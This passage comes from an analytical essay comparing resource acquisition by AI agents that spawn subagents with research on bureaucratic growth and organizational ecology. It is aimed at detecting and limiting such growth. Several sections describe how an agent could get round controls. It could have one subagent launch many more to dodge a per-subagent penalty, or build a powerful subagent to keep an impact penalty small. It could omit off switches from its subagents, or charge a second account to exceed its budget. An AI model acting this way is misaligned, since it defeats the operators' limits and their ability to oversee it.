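(The left side can be the score of any workable plan that uses the resources, not only the best.) Designers can try to break this condition by making the agent care more about what it would be taking, or by giving it a task in which extra resources add little. The agent may still gather resources if they succeed, because the theorem's condition is sufficient for gathering but not necessary.

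A task with a clear end removes an agent's incentive to gather resources only if continuing to act would set back its goal. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational, since it would only delay the milk. Delay does not matter in the same way to an agent Bostrom describes, whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again to be sure, and then check the count, gaining a little certainty each time. It could keep acquiring resources for these checks indefinitely, as long as they have no downside and no other action is better.

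A small example shows how the penalty for each subagent works. An agent has finished a repair that is worth 100 points if it is sound and nothing if it is faulty, and it has an 8% chance of being faulty. Each subagent that checks the repair halves the remaining chance of a fault. The last column subtracts the penalty of 1.5 points per checker.

| Checkers | Remaining chance of a fault | Expected value | Expected value minus price |
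|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 92 | 92 |
| 1 | 4% | 96 | 94.5 |
| 2 | 2% | 98 | 95 |
| 3 | 1% | 99 | 94.5 |
| 10 | 0.008% | 99.99 | 84.99 |

The agent does best to stop at two checkers when each one has a price, but without the price there is no best number, because another checker always adds some benefit. Checkers that run on the same model would probably miss some of the same faults, so the returns would fall faster, but even a tiny return favors adding another checker when checkers are free.

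Training might restrain agents as the price does here. Thorstad says that he has plenty of use for money but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do with real tools over many hours. Moral restraint may also help less with subagents than with bank robbery, since starting an eleventh checker isn't obviously wrong.

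### Why subagents are a special case

Suppose the designer deducts 1.5 points for each subagent that the agent starts itself. The agent could start one checker and tell it to start nine more. The repair then gets ten checks for a deduction of only 1.5 points, and the agent's score rises from 95 to about 98.5. If the designer instead deducts 1.5 points for every subagent in the tree, the deduction for ten checkers is 15 points, and two is again the best number.

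The same loophole is a known problem for impact measures, which are penalties meant to keep an agent from changing the world, or its own abilities, more than its task requires. Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, penalizes the agent for changes in how well it could achieve a set of other goals. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a powerful subagent while keeping its own abilities about the same. The penalty would stay small, although the two together could do far more than the agent could alone.

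Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, raise a similar problem about shutdown. They want an agent to accept being switched off and to ensure that any systems it builds do too. An agent that is merely indifferent to being switched off has no particular reason to give its subagents a working off switch. None of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements.

Omohundro anticipated this kind of workaround in his talk, suggesting that a system with a built-in aversion to changing its own code might build "proxy agents" to run the changed code. Keeping copies in several places would also protect a system against damage, because losing one would matter less. A modest goal may not prevent an agent from building subagents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention agents that accept any plan above some threshold instead of looking for the best one, and remark that building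 a powerful subagent is a sure way to clear the threshold. The subagent might not be limited in the same way.

An agent has reasons not to delegate. Omohundro notes that a system can be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's, so handing work to a proxy is risky. A subagent that works from a short brief may well misunderstand the purpose of the task.

An agent might also use this loophole without meaning to, leaving a subagent to launch the checkers just because its brief was vague. The designer's penalty would still miss them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers failures in which agent populations replicate or capture shared infrastructure, and limits on individual agents can miss both. The practical answer is to apply limits to the whole tree of agents. Claude Code's optional spending cap now does this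 for money, but it doesn't cover passwords or scheduled jobs.

### Four signs of acquisition

If all four premises hold, a system that gathers resources for general use should look different from an overloaded one in several ways.

A surplus of workers can help distinguish resource gathering from overload. Under overload there is a backlog, so another worker usually increases output. A system that gathers resources for later would keep adding workers even when each new one contributed almost nothing to the task. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system shifts resources between uses until an extra unit brings the same benefit in each. If it gives up resources for a twelfth subagent that adds nothing to the job, it presumably values that subagent for something else. But a surplus can also build up because extra subagents take nothing away from other uses, as in the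 checker example, where an agent concerned only with the repair then adds to its surplus endlessly. Uncertainty can also produce a surplus, since an agent that expects anywhere from five to fifty files may sensibly prepare for fifty and then find five.

If an agent is acquiring resources, the structure it builds should also stay in place after the task ends, because a reserve is useful for later goals, whereas an overloaded queue clears once outside work stops arriving. But leftovers often remain only because nobody wrote the code to remove them. For instance, Claude Code stores transcripts because of a default setting, not because of the agent's goals. A more informative test would be to delete the leftovers and see whether the agent rebuilds them when it has no new work, though an agent that expects a follow-up request might have a good reason to rebuild its notes.

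The kind of resource an agent gathers also helps distinguish overload from a general preference for resources. An overloaded agent needs something specific, such as more agents to read the unread files. The argument from instrumental convergence predicts a preference for things that would help with many goals, such as money, server time, administrator rights and permission to start more agents. But these general-purpose resources are often the easiest to get, so an agent may take them for convenience. It may need only one request to get an administrator password but six to get six narrow permissions, and many developers grant broad access to save themselves trouble. Taking broad access is stronger evidence of a general preference for resources when a narrow permission was just as easy to get.

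Finally, the size of a reserve for unknown future goals has little to do with the size of the current task. If a job shrinks from 1,000 files to 10, the number of workers should fall sharply when they are there to do the job, but might stay about the same when they are a reserve. Fixed overhead can also keep the number steady, for instance when a standing instruction calls for five reviewers on every job, and so can a cap that large and small jobs both reach. Parkinson's promotion rule would have the same effect. An agent can also be acquiring resources without showing this pattern. If larger jobs come with larger budgets, an agent that takes whatever it can get will take more on the larger jobs, and its growth will seem to follow the task.

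## Studies of how human bureaucracies grow

Parkinson (1955) argued in *Parkinson's Law* that the number of officials has nothing to do with the amount of work. He cited the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy, which grew from 2,000 officials in 1914 to 3,569 in 1928. That was a 78% increase, although the number of capital ships (the largest warships) in commission fell from 62 to 20. He also cited the Colonial Office, whose staff rose from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, by which time Britain was giving up its colonies.

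If Parkinson was right and agents behave like officials, a system could grow larger than its task requires without gathering resources for later use. Growth would then be poor evidence that a system is gathering such resources, even when its workload has stayed flat.

### Parkinson's mechanism and his figures

Parkinson imagines an official called A who feels overworked. Sharing the job with an equal would create a rival for promotion, so A asks for two assistants, C and D. He asks for two because a single assistant would be almost his equal. When C feels overworked too, A gets him two assistants of his own, and then two for D to keep the peace. Seven people now do what one did. All of them are busy, because every incoming letter passes between them for drafts, amendments and comments before A sends the same reply he would have written alone.

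The story combines two causes. Officials gain from having subordinates, and officials make work for each other. Only the first of these requires ambition.

Parkinson's essay is satire. Its formula for annual recruitment adds man-hours to years of age, and he claims that the result will always lie between 5.17% and 6.56% of existing staff, regardless of the amount of work. Readers have still taken his figures seriously. According to The Spectator (1958), the Admiralty table proved his point "coldly and unarguably". In *Many more Admirals than ships* (2026), the British politician John Redwood calls the essay a great satire but also a documentary.

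The figures show offices growing in peacetime, but less uniformly than Parkinson suggests. He gets similar rates for the two departments, 5.6% a year for the Admiralty and an average of 5.9% for the Colonial Office, by dividing the total percentage increase by the number of years. With compounding, the Admiralty grew by 4.2% a year, and the Colonial Office by 4.9% before the Second World War and 5.5% after it. He leaves out the war years for the Colonial Office, which account for 689 of its 1,289 additional staff, but his Admiralty comparison includes the First World War. Because he gives Admiralty figures for only two dates, we can't tell whether it grew steadily or took on staff for the war and kept some of them.

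The choice of denominator matters even more. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of officials per capital ship rose from 32 to 178, more than fivefold. Per thousand officers and men it rose from 14 to 36, and per thousand dockyard workers from 35 to 57, an increase of only 63%. Capital ships are a poor measure of the work of a navy that was adding submarines and aircraft. Parkinson anticipates this objection. He replies that new technology would add technicians, whom he counts among the dockyard officials, and that the number of dockyard officials rose by only 40%. But new equipment may also make work for the officials in London who order and pay for it.

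Parkinson says that the Admiralty staff grew from 8,118 in 1935 to 33,788 in 1954, but these figures probably include dockyard officials and clerks, whom the earlier series leaves out. In 1928 there were 3,569 Admiralty officials and 4,558 dockyard officials and clerks, for a total of 8,127, close to the 1935 figure. If the 1935 figure counts both groups, the staff did not grow between 1928 and 1935, although by Parkinson's law it should have grown by about 40%. Redwood treats the later figures as a continuation of the earlier series, but then the staff would have more than doubled in those seven years, in peacetime and under a treaty that limited the Admiralty's ships.

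The Colonial Office had fewer colonies but also new work. Parliament passed laws in 1940 and 1945 to fund colonial development, and preparing a territory for self-government may take more staff than ruling it. The civil service as a whole was shrinking at the time. In December 1955, a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor, R. A. Butler, whether he knew of Parkinson's law. Butler answered that the non-industrial civil service had lost some 50,000 staff since October 1951 (Hansard (1955)). Some of that fall probably came from the end of wartime controls such as rationing, and Butler had a political reason to choose a flattering period. But Parkinson also chose his departments, and growth in two of them doesn't establish a general law.

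### How administration scales with size

Sociologists later compared many organizations at once, usually by their administrative ratio. In 1970, Blau published a theory based on the 53 US agencies that ran unemployment insurance and job placement, and on their 1,201 local offices. The agencies did much the same job under the same federal law, so differences in their structure are unlikely to be due to differences in their work.

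Larger agencies had more divisions, levels and job titles, but the number of these rose more and more slowly with size. Agencies with more kinds of units needed more administrators to coordinate them. However, a supervisor in a large agency could oversee more people doing similar work, so fewer supervisors were needed relative to its size. This reduction outweighed the extra administrators needed for coordination, so administrators made up a smaller share of staff in large agencies than in small ones, contrary to what Parkinson's story suggests.

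A scaling exponent puts the relationship between size and administration into one number. If an organization has N people and r of them are managers, then

r = r₀ × N^β

where r₀ is a constant and β is the exponent. At β = 1, managers increase in proportion to the staff. Below 1 they increase more slowly, and above 1 they increase faster.

*How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (Yang, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) estimates β for cities, living cells and several kinds of organizations. The table applies some of these exponents to an organization that grows from 100 people, 10 of them managers, to 1,000.

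| β | Where it applies | Managers among 1,000 people | People per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 2,759 South Korean companies | 52 | 19 |
| 0.91 | 802 Norwegian companies | 81 | 12 |
| 0.94 | 121 US federal agencies | 87 | 11 |
| 1 | strict proportion | 100 | 10 |
| 1.28 | lawyers in 422 US cities | 191 | 5 |
| 2 | the model below, without teams | 1,000 | 1 |

Every exponent for managers was below 1, even allowing for the margins of error, including the 0.85 for 1,344 American universities. Bigger organizations thus have fewer managers per head, as Blau found. Larger cities have more, but the comparison is looser because Yang and colleagues count lawyers as a city's managers, since they settle conflicts between residents.

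Yang and colleagues explain this with a model in which any two workers may come into conflict, for instance by duplicating work. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of workers, so if each manager can resolve a fixed number of conflicts, the number of managers must grow the same way. In their example, f workers cause about 0.1 × f² conflicts, a manager resolves 10 of them, and a manager costs half of what a worker produces. Ten workers then need one manager, and a hundred workers need 99. Output minus the cost of managers peaks at about 100 workers. Each additional worker reduces it, and at about 200 workers the managers cost as much as the workers produce.

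Organizations avoid this by dividing into teams. If most conflicts happen inside teams of a fixed size, the number of teams and the number of managers both grow in proportion to the number of workers, and β falls to about 1. The exponents for companies and agencies are close to 1 but somewhat below it, which Yang and colleagues attribute to economies of scale. They classified the organizations as modular from general knowledge and didn't measure who interacts with whom, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

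Organizations with more varied work also tend to have more managers than their size predicts. Yang and colleagues measured variety by how evenly staff are spread over different occupations. Its correlation with having extra managers was 0.59 across industries but only 0.20 across federal agencies, where variety accounts for about 4% of the differences. This supports Blau's point about coordination, though only weakly for government agencies.

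None of this tests Parkinson's law directly. A comparison of large and small agencies in one year may show fewer managers per employee in the large ones even if that ratio is rising every year in all of them. Yang and colleagues note that administrative costs have risen over time in many places, including universities, but do not settle why. Their count also leaves out the hours that teachers and engineers spend filling in forms.

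### When the work shrinks

School districts are useful for studying how organizations grow and shrink, because enrollment measures their workload fairly well and often falls. John Freeman and Michael Hannan studied California school districts in *Growth and Decline Processes in Organizations* (1975). In growing districts, the number of teachers and the number of administrative and support staff both rose with enrollment. In shrinking districts, the number of teachers fell with enrollment, but the number of administrative and support staff fell much less.

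The finding also makes it harder to compare districts by size. A district that has shrunk from 8,000 pupils to 5,000 will probably have more administrators than one that has just grown from 3,000 to 5,000, because its administrative ratio reflects its peak enrollment as well as its current enrollment.

*The Fiscal and Resource Effects of Enrollment Increases and Decreases* (Lee and Scafidi, 2025) provides the best modern evidence, using data on 11,451 American school districts from 1999 to 2019. Districts with falling enrollment lost 3.7 million pupils in total but gained 17,410 staff. Districts with rising enrollment added one employee for every six additional pupils. At that rate, the shrinking districts would have cut about 630,000 jobs.

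That comparison overstates the ratchet because schools almost everywhere were adding staff per pupil. Lee and Scafidi account for this by estimating the effects of growth and decline separately, each relative to districts with stable enrollment. Their estimates without controls for pupil characteristics, converted into numbers of people, give the following differences from a stable district.

| Change in enrollment | Teachers | Administrators |
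|---|---|---|
| Up 10% in one year | +4% | +4% |
| Down 10% in one year | −3% | −2% |
| Up 10% over 20 years | +9% | +9% |
| Down 10% over 20 years | −7% | −4% |

Staff numbers adjust slowly to both growth and decline, so much of what looks like a ratchet after one year is only a delay. After 20 years, growth has increased the numbers of teachers and administrators nearly proportionally. Decline has reduced the number of teachers by about two thirds of the proportional amount, but the number of administrators by only 40% of it, so the administrative ratchet is real but partial.

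Lee and Scafidi attribute the difference mainly to money. Many states delay funding cuts when pupils leave, typically for one to three years, and local taxes don't fall automatically. Over the 20 years, a 1% drop in enrollment went with a rise of about 1.4% in local revenue per pupil. Districts therefore still had the income to keep their staff. Some administrative posts are also a fixed cost, since a district needs one superintendent whether it has 2,000 pupils or 4,000.

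An earlier study of 509 Michigan school districts in the 1970s, which Lee and Scafidi summarize, found a similar imbalance in spending. When enrollment fell by 1%, spending per pupil rose by 0.79%, so total spending hardly changed. When enrollment rose by 1%, spending per pupil fell by only 0.10%.

Growth can also create commitments that are hard to undo. In an example from Education Next's *Funding Phantom Students*, a district gains 200 pupils who bring in more money than they cost, and it spends the surplus on pay raises, smaller classes and district-wide programs. When 200 pupils later leave, the district loses more than $2.1 million but can save only about $910,000 on teachers and supplies. According to an opinion piece in Education Week (2006), each such program has its own director and core staff regardless of how many pupils there are, and each fights for its budget. Districts rarely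 merge programs, so they must either abolish a whole one, which is unpopular, or trim them all slightly.

The Education Next example assumes that revenue falls in line with enrollment, but Lee and Scafidi show that it often doesn't. Still, both accounts explain the ratchet even if no one wants a larger staff for its own sake. A district can keep its staff when revenue holds up, and separate programs make it awkward to let them go.

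### Budgets as a goal

The economist William Niskanen assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to get the largest possible budget, in a model he published in 1968 and expanded into a book in 1971. Salary, reputation, power and the ability to hand out jobs all tend to rise with the budget, and so does the amount of public service the bureau can provide. Both idealists and careerists therefore have a reason to ask for more. This is similar to the argument for instrumental resource acquisition, with a budget in place of computing time.

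The bureau can get more than it should because the legislature knows roughly what the service is worth but not what it needs to cost. The bureau offers a package, and the legislature accepts it as long as the total value is at least the total cost.

A bureau that carries out safety inspections at $60 each can illustrate Niskanen's model. The first inspection is worth $100 to the public, and each further one is worth $1 less than the one before. A legislature that knew all this would stop at about 40 inspections, where another one is worth just what it costs. The bureau instead proposes 80. Their total value and total cost are both about $4,800, so the legislature has no reason to refuse the package as a whole. But the last inspection is worth only about $20, and the loss on the second 40 cancels the entire gain from the first 40.

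The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy replied, most fully in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), that senior officials benefit more from some parts of a budget than from others. A bureau spends some of its money on its own staff and offices, pays some to contractors or members of the public, and passes some on to other public bodies. Senior officials gain little from the last two. If a pensions department pays out an extra billion dollars in pensions, its officials get no extra pay or assistants. An official who pushes for a larger budget also takes on the effort and risk of doing so, but has to share the benefits with colleagues.

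Dunleavy thought that senior officials would rather shape their bureau than enlarge it. They prefer interesting policy work in a small group close to ministers, and would be glad to move routine work, along with its large staff, elsewhere. On this view, a self-interested official may well shrink the bureau.

The evidence for either model is mixed. In *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), André Blais and Stéphane Dion reviewed the research on Niskanen's model and concluded that officials tend to ask for larger budgets, though it is less clear whether they get them. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that the growth of a US federal agency had little effect on what its employees earned, which is evidence against one of the motives Niskanen proposed.

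Dunleavy's model seems to fit what happened in Britain after 1988, when the government moved most civil servants out of the central departments and into separate executive agencies. But ministers wanted this reform too, so the same outcome could have come from officials shaping their bureaus or doing as they were told. David Marsh, David Richards and Martin Smith interviewed senior officials for a study published in 2000 and argued that politicians did more to bring the reform about than the model allows.

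### Need, coordination and self-interest

Researchers have mostly tried to isolate need by measuring the work and looking at what it doesn't explain. In *Limits to bureaucratic growth*, Meyer, Stevenson and Webster (1985) tested how far measures of municipal finance departments' tasks accounted for the departments' size. The chapter concludes with the question "Why does year cause growth?" If the calendar year still predicts a department's size after accounting for the measured tasks, it must be a proxy for something else that changes over time, which could be Parkinson's mechanism or work that nobody measured.

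The school data have the same problem. Lee and Scafidi estimate that a district with as many pupils in 2019 as 20 years earlier would have 53% more administrators and about 5% more teachers. The figure for administrators is still 53% after adjusting for changes in the share of pupils who are poor or need special education. This effect is much bigger than the ratchet, and at first sight it looks like Parkinson's law. The percentage is probably inflated, because the average counts every district equally, and a small district that goes from one administrator to two has grown by 100%. Even so, enrollment explains little of the increase.

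New rules could explain some of the growth in school administration, since they add work without adding pupils. Neely, in *School Finance and Education Policy*, found that districts that depend more on federal money have higher administrative overhead. The pattern used to be the opposite, and he links the reversal to changes in federal policy. Dobbin and Sutton studied 279 American organizations and found that new laws on discrimination, safety and benefits led them to set up departments to manage compliance. Managers later stopped mentioning the laws and defended the same departments as good for business. An organization's stated reason for keeping an office may therefore have little to do with why it created the office.

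Coordination has been easier to isolate because it should depend on the number of people, the variety of their work and how they are divided into teams, all of which researchers can measure. Blau held the task nearly constant by studying agencies with the same job, and Yang and colleagues tested variety separately from size. But these methods can't show how much of the coordination was necessary, since Parkinson's seven officials would also appear in the data as an office with a lot to coordinate.

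Self-interest is the hardest of the three to identify, because a greedy official and a conscientious one would both request a larger budget. The most informative tests check for a benefit to the official that doesn't depend on the work, as Johnson and Libecap did with salaries. An experiment would be better still, but it would be hard to give identical bureaus different workloads, or to remove the promotion prospects of half the officials and see whether hiring slows.

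### What could carry over to agents

The way coordination grows with the number of workers is the finding most likely to apply to AI agents, because it depends on how many units can interfere with each other, whether they are people or programs. A group of agents that all edit the same code and message each other directly resembles the model without teams, so its coordination should grow faster than the number of workers, with an exponent between 1 and 2. In a delegation tree where each subagent reports only to its parent and works on separate files, the exponent should be closer to 1. The specific numbers from human organizations are probably a poor guide, because time and attention limit how many people a manager can supervise, whereas a coordinating agent is limited by the size of its context window and the length of the reports it has to read.

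Parkinson's second cause, that officials make work for each other, doesn't require ambition either. Every subagent needs a brief and produces a report, and a reviewer that finds something to criticize in each draft causes another round of edits. All the agents can be busy, as Parkinson's officials were, while the result is no better than one agent could have produced alone.

Parkinson's first cause of bureaucratic growth depends on officials' careers, and a subagent has no salary, pension or prospect of promotion. The promotion rule that Klimek and colleagues turned into equations can still describe an agent system in which workers often become coordinators, but they must do so for a different reason, such as an instruction to delegate or a habit learned in training.

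The ratchet partly applies to agent systems. A token budget that stays the same when the work shrinks is like a school district whose funding holds up, and a saved role with its own instructions is a little like a program with its own director. But employment contracts, unions and angry parents make a school district hard to shrink, while nothing comparable protects a subagent, which can be closed with a single command. If extra agents are still running long after the work has gone, there are therefore fewer innocent explanations than there would be for extra administrators.

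Most of the reasons Niskanen's official wants a larger budget don't apply to agents, though the wish to provide more of the service does. The official's bargaining position also applies. A user who asks for a thorough code review can judge whether the result is worth $48 but may not know that a $24 review would have found nearly all the same bugs. If training rewards the number of bugs found and ignores the cost, the agent may learn to spend as much as the user will tolerate, even if training never rewards a larger budget in itself. That would reproduce the overspending in Niskanen's model, and putting a price on each subagent should reduce it.

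Dunleavy's distinction between kinds of budget also applies to AI agents. An agent that starts 300 workers for 300 spreadsheet rows passes nearly all of its budget on to them and has nothing left when they finish. An agent that starts three helpers but keeps a server, a password and the right to start more has a much smaller total budget but controls a larger share of it. That share is more useful than the total for detecting resource acquisition.

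## Organizational ecology and what limits a growing population

Parkinson explained growth by what individual officials want. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman, the sociologists who studied the California school districts, proposed studying whole populations of organizations, such as all the labor unions in a country, and explaining their changes by births and deaths. They proposed this because of organizations' inertia. If organizations rarely manage to change, a population changes mainly because some disappear and different ones replace them, and any one manager's choices explain little.

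*Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008) lists the sources of inertia that Hannan and Freeman named in a second paper, published in 1984. These sources include money already spent on equipment, vested interests, and legal barriers to entering or leaving a market. In the 1984 paper, Hannan and Freeman also argued that inertia helps organizations survive, because modern societies favor those that perform reliably and can account for what they do, both of which are difficult for an organization that keeps reorganizing.

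For runaway growth, the useful part of this approach is its explanation of how growth can stop without anyone deciding to stop it.

### How density changes births and deaths

Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, describes two opposite effects of density, the number of organizations in a population. When a new kind of organization appears, such as the car company in the late 19th century, it lacks legitimacy, meaning that nobody takes it for granted yet. Investors are wary, and suppliers and customers have to learn what the business is. Each new company makes the next one easier to start, though by less each time. Competition makes new companies harder to start. It depends on the number of pairs of companies that might compete, so it is slight at first and then increases at a growing rate.

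The founding rate should therefore rise with density and later fall. One common formula for this is

founding rate = c × exp(aN − bN²)

where N is the number of organizations and c is the founding rate when there are none. The aN term stands for legitimacy and the bN² term for competition. The rate peaks at N = a/(2b). With a = 0.02 and b = 0.0001, the peak is at 100 organizations, where the rate is about 2.7 times c.

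The death rate should do the reverse, falling at first and then rising. Suppose c is 10 foundings a year and each organization has a 5% chance of dying per year when density is close to zero. Suppose also that density divides the death rate by the same factor by which it multiplies the founding rate. (Real populations would have separate values of a and b for deaths.)

| Organizations | Foundings per year | Chance of dying per year | Deaths per year |
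|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 2.4% | 1 |
| 100 | 27 | 1.8% | 2 |
| 150 | 21 | 2.4% | 4 |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 10 |
| 250 | 3 | 17% | 44 |

The population stops growing at 200 organizations, where foundings equal deaths. This is its carrying capacity, the number of organizations the environment can sustain. Foundings peak at half that density, so the population keeps growing after the founding rate starts to fall. A branching process with a constant reproduction number has no carrying capacity.

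### The test on labor unions

In *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, Hannan and Freeman (1987) tested the half of the model that covers foundings on American labor unions. They reconstructed the histories of national unions from 1836 to 1985, identified 479 foundings, and compared how well several formulas accounted for the time between successive foundings.

In the simplest formula, foundings arrive at a constant rate, which is a Poisson process. In another, the Yule process, every existing union adds the same amount to the founding rate, which leads to exponential growth. The formulas that fitted best had the predicted rise and fall, in a slightly different form from the one above:

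founding rate = c × N^α × exp(−βN²)

With α at about 0.42 and β at about 0.000021, the founding rate peaks at about 100 unions, where it is a little over twice the rate at 10. Adding the second term, which lets the rate fall at high density, improved the fit far more than chance would explain (χ² = 21.9 with one degree of freedom). The number of foundings in the previous year had a similar, separate effect. The rate rose with that number up to about 15 and fell beyond it. Real wages, business failures and national income had no systematic effect once the model included density.

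The downturn in the founding rate is less certain than the rise. There were never more than 211 unions, and the estimated founding rate at that number is still two thirds of its peak. Hannan and Freeman's carrying capacity of about 340 unions therefore depends on extending the curve well beyond the data. The number of unions was also high only in the twentieth century, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in American labor.

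### What the counts measure

In 1996, Carroll, who had helped develop the model, reported that the overwhelming majority of tests on other populations supported it. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, found strong evidence for foundings but mixed results for deaths. Defenders of the model blame most of the failures on data that omit a population's early years, when legitimacy should matter most. Singh and Lumsden accept this only in part, because studies of telephone companies included some early data and still showed only competition.

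Critics have mainly attacked the treatment of legitimacy, because these studies count organizations and infer legitimacy from the count. Zucker, a sociologist, objected that nobody had demonstrated the link, and that organizations in a crowded population might be dying from a loss of legitimacy rather than from competition. Carroll and Hannan replied that other sociologists also measure legitimacy indirectly. Singh and Lumsden add that in the semiconductor industry, the early rise in foundings could come from companies learning and copying technical skills. This objection is strong because copying would produce the same curve. The data support a rise and fall in foundings much more strongly than any particular explanation for it.

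A count also gives every organization the same weight. The union of siderographers, skilled printers of currency and stock certificates, never had more than 300 members, but it counts as much as a union with a million. When Barnett and Amburgey included the combined size of telephone companies as well as their number, the predicted pattern disappeared. Carroll answers that many later studies control for size and still find the pattern. The number of organizations and their total size can also change separately. The number of American unions leveled off about 40 years before their membership began to grow rapidly, and Barron (1999), in *The Structuring of Organizational Populations*, models populations in which the number of organizations falls while their total size increases. A system with a stable number of subagents could likewise use more and more computing time.

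The basic model also can't explain steep declines. It predicts that a population will level off near its peak, but the number of American car makers fell from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945. Estimates from one population also don't transfer well to others. *Organizational Form Emergence*, a meta-analysis, found that the early boost from density is positive on average but varies widely, and tends to be stronger in manufacturing and for-profit industries. Values of a and b from labor unions would therefore be useless for predicting the number of subagents.

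### Whether rules breed rules

Schulz (1998) used the methods of population ecology to test whether rules within an organization lead to more rules. In data from a large American research university, he found that the more rules the university had, the more slowly it produced new ones. He argues that a rule turns a problem into routine, so an organization with many rules meets fewer situations that it has no procedure for. It therefore learns less from new experience and has less reason to write another rule.

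Suppose a university meets 20 problems a year, spread evenly over 100 possible kinds, and writes a rule whenever it meets a kind that no rule covers. It writes about 20 rules in the first year, but only 10 a year once it has 50 rules and two a year once it has 90. If each existing rule instead led to 0.1 new rules a year, the university would write five a year at 50 rules and nine at 90. The rate of new rules falls as rules accumulate under the first explanation and rises under the second, and Schulz's data favor the first. March, Schulz and Zhou developed the idea in *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), a book about Stanford University's written rules. It treats existing rules as absorbing problems that would otherwise create a demand for new rules.

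Even when the university creates rules more slowly, the total keeps rising as long as it rarely repeals any. It can also lengthen an old rule without adding to the count. Rules from outside can start a new round of rule-making. *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) examines how national and supranational rules led to further rules inside Gasunie, a Dutch gas network company.

An agent system's saved roles and standing instructions could follow Schulz's pattern, because a new role is most useful when no existing role covers the task. If a system keeps adding roles at the same rate while the kinds of task stay the same, something other than uncovered tasks is driving the growth. The agent may simply not check which roles it already has.

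### Why government agencies seemed immortal

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis followed 426 government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in the Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Kaufman's earlier *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) had largely supported the reputation of government agencies for never dying. According to Lewis, Kaufman looked at 421 US agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended.

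Much of the difference comes from which agencies each of them counted. Kaufman compared lists from 1923 and 1973, so his sample leaves out short-lived agencies that opened and closed between those years. His 421 agencies also include those that first appear on the 1973 list and had little or no time to end. Among those that already existed in 1923, about 15% had gone by 1973. Kaufman looked only at agencies within executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Lewis also defined an ending broadly, counting an agency as ended if it changed its name, location and functions, even if its staff carried on.

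The gap between the annual rates is even wider. A loss of 15% over 50 years is about 0.3% a year, while Lewis's 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years come to 3.8% a year. At Lewis's rate, half of all agencies would disappear within about 18 years.

Kaufman's mistake would be easy to repeat with subagents. Two lists of running subagents, made an hour apart, would omit every subagent that started and finished in between, so the few long-lived ones would look typical.

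Lewis also tested what makes agencies end. An agency's risk of ending was about two thirds higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. Competition between agencies did not seem to raise the risk. Agencies were less likely to end in years when the government added more of them, perhaps because tax revenue was growing too. This is only indirect evidence against density dependence, since Lewis measured the yearly increase in agencies and not their total number, but it suggests that a population may show no sign of crowding as long as its budget grows with it.

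### Subagents as a population

Carroll defines a population as all the organizations that have the same form and depend on the same resources. This suggests treating all subagents of one kind that draw on the same budget as a population, even if they belong to different delegation trees. The table lists proposed counterparts for the other variables.

| In the model | For subagents | Complication |
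|---|---|---|
| Birth | the launch of a subagent with its own context | resuming a finished subagent adds a worker without a birth |
| Death | the closing of a subagent for good | a finished subagent may only be dormant |
| Density | the number of subagents open at one moment | an idle subagent uses fewer resources than a running one |
| Niche | the work and tools that one kind of subagent can use | some subagents create work for others, as writers do for reviewers |
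| Carrying capacity | the number at which launches and closings balance | a fixed cap can hold the number lower |

Deaths are ambiguous for unions too, since 203 of the unions that ended disbanded and 270 merged or joined another union. A subagent's findings also often survive its end, in the context of the agent that started it. Different kinds of subagents also need separate counts. Hannan and Freeman found that the growth of industrial unions, which organized everyone at a workplace, held back the founding of craft unions, but the number of craft unions had no effect on the founding of industrial ones.

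Subagents clearly compete, since they share processing capacity, files and the coordinator's context. Legitimacy has a less obvious counterpart, which may be precedent, since an agent with several successful delegations in its context might delegate more readily. A saved role also makes the next subagent a little easier to launch, much as existing unions trained people who could start new ones.

### Where the analogy is weak

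Starting a union takes organizers, members and money, but an agent that already has the right tool can start a subagent with one call. The early stage, in which each birth makes the next one easier, may therefore be very short or missing. The launch rate would then be roughly proportional to the number of agents that can launch others, as in the Yule process.

Short lifetimes weaken the argument from inertia. A subagent that lasts ten minutes has little time to become hard to change, and an operator can change its instructions before the next launch. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that politicians hesitate to end an agency because they can't undo the decision and a replacement is costly. Neither reason applies to closing most subagents. Ecological models probably fit roles, notes and scheduled jobs better, because these last much longer than the subagents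 that use them.

The biggest difference from populations of organizations is the operator's budget. If a project has $60 an hour to spend and each running subagent costs $3 an hour, the number can't stay above 20. A population that levels off at 20 is then limited by the budget, and the plateau isn't evidence that density limits growth. The limit holds only while the agents can't change the budget. An agent with broad permissions might find a second account to charge, which would raise its own carrying capacity. That would be stronger evidence of resource acquisition than any number of subagents within the original budget.

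### What agent logs would have to show

The density model is worth using only if it predicts launches better than simpler models. Suppose subagents last ten minutes on average, so the number that close each hour is six times the number open, and the budget allows 20 open at once. The table gives launches per hour under four models, which I have set to give the same rate when ten subagents are open. In the exponential model, each open subagent leads to nine launches an hour. The density model has a = 0.2 and b = 0.01.

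| Open subagents | Steady outside work | Exponential | Budget-limited | Density-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 70 |
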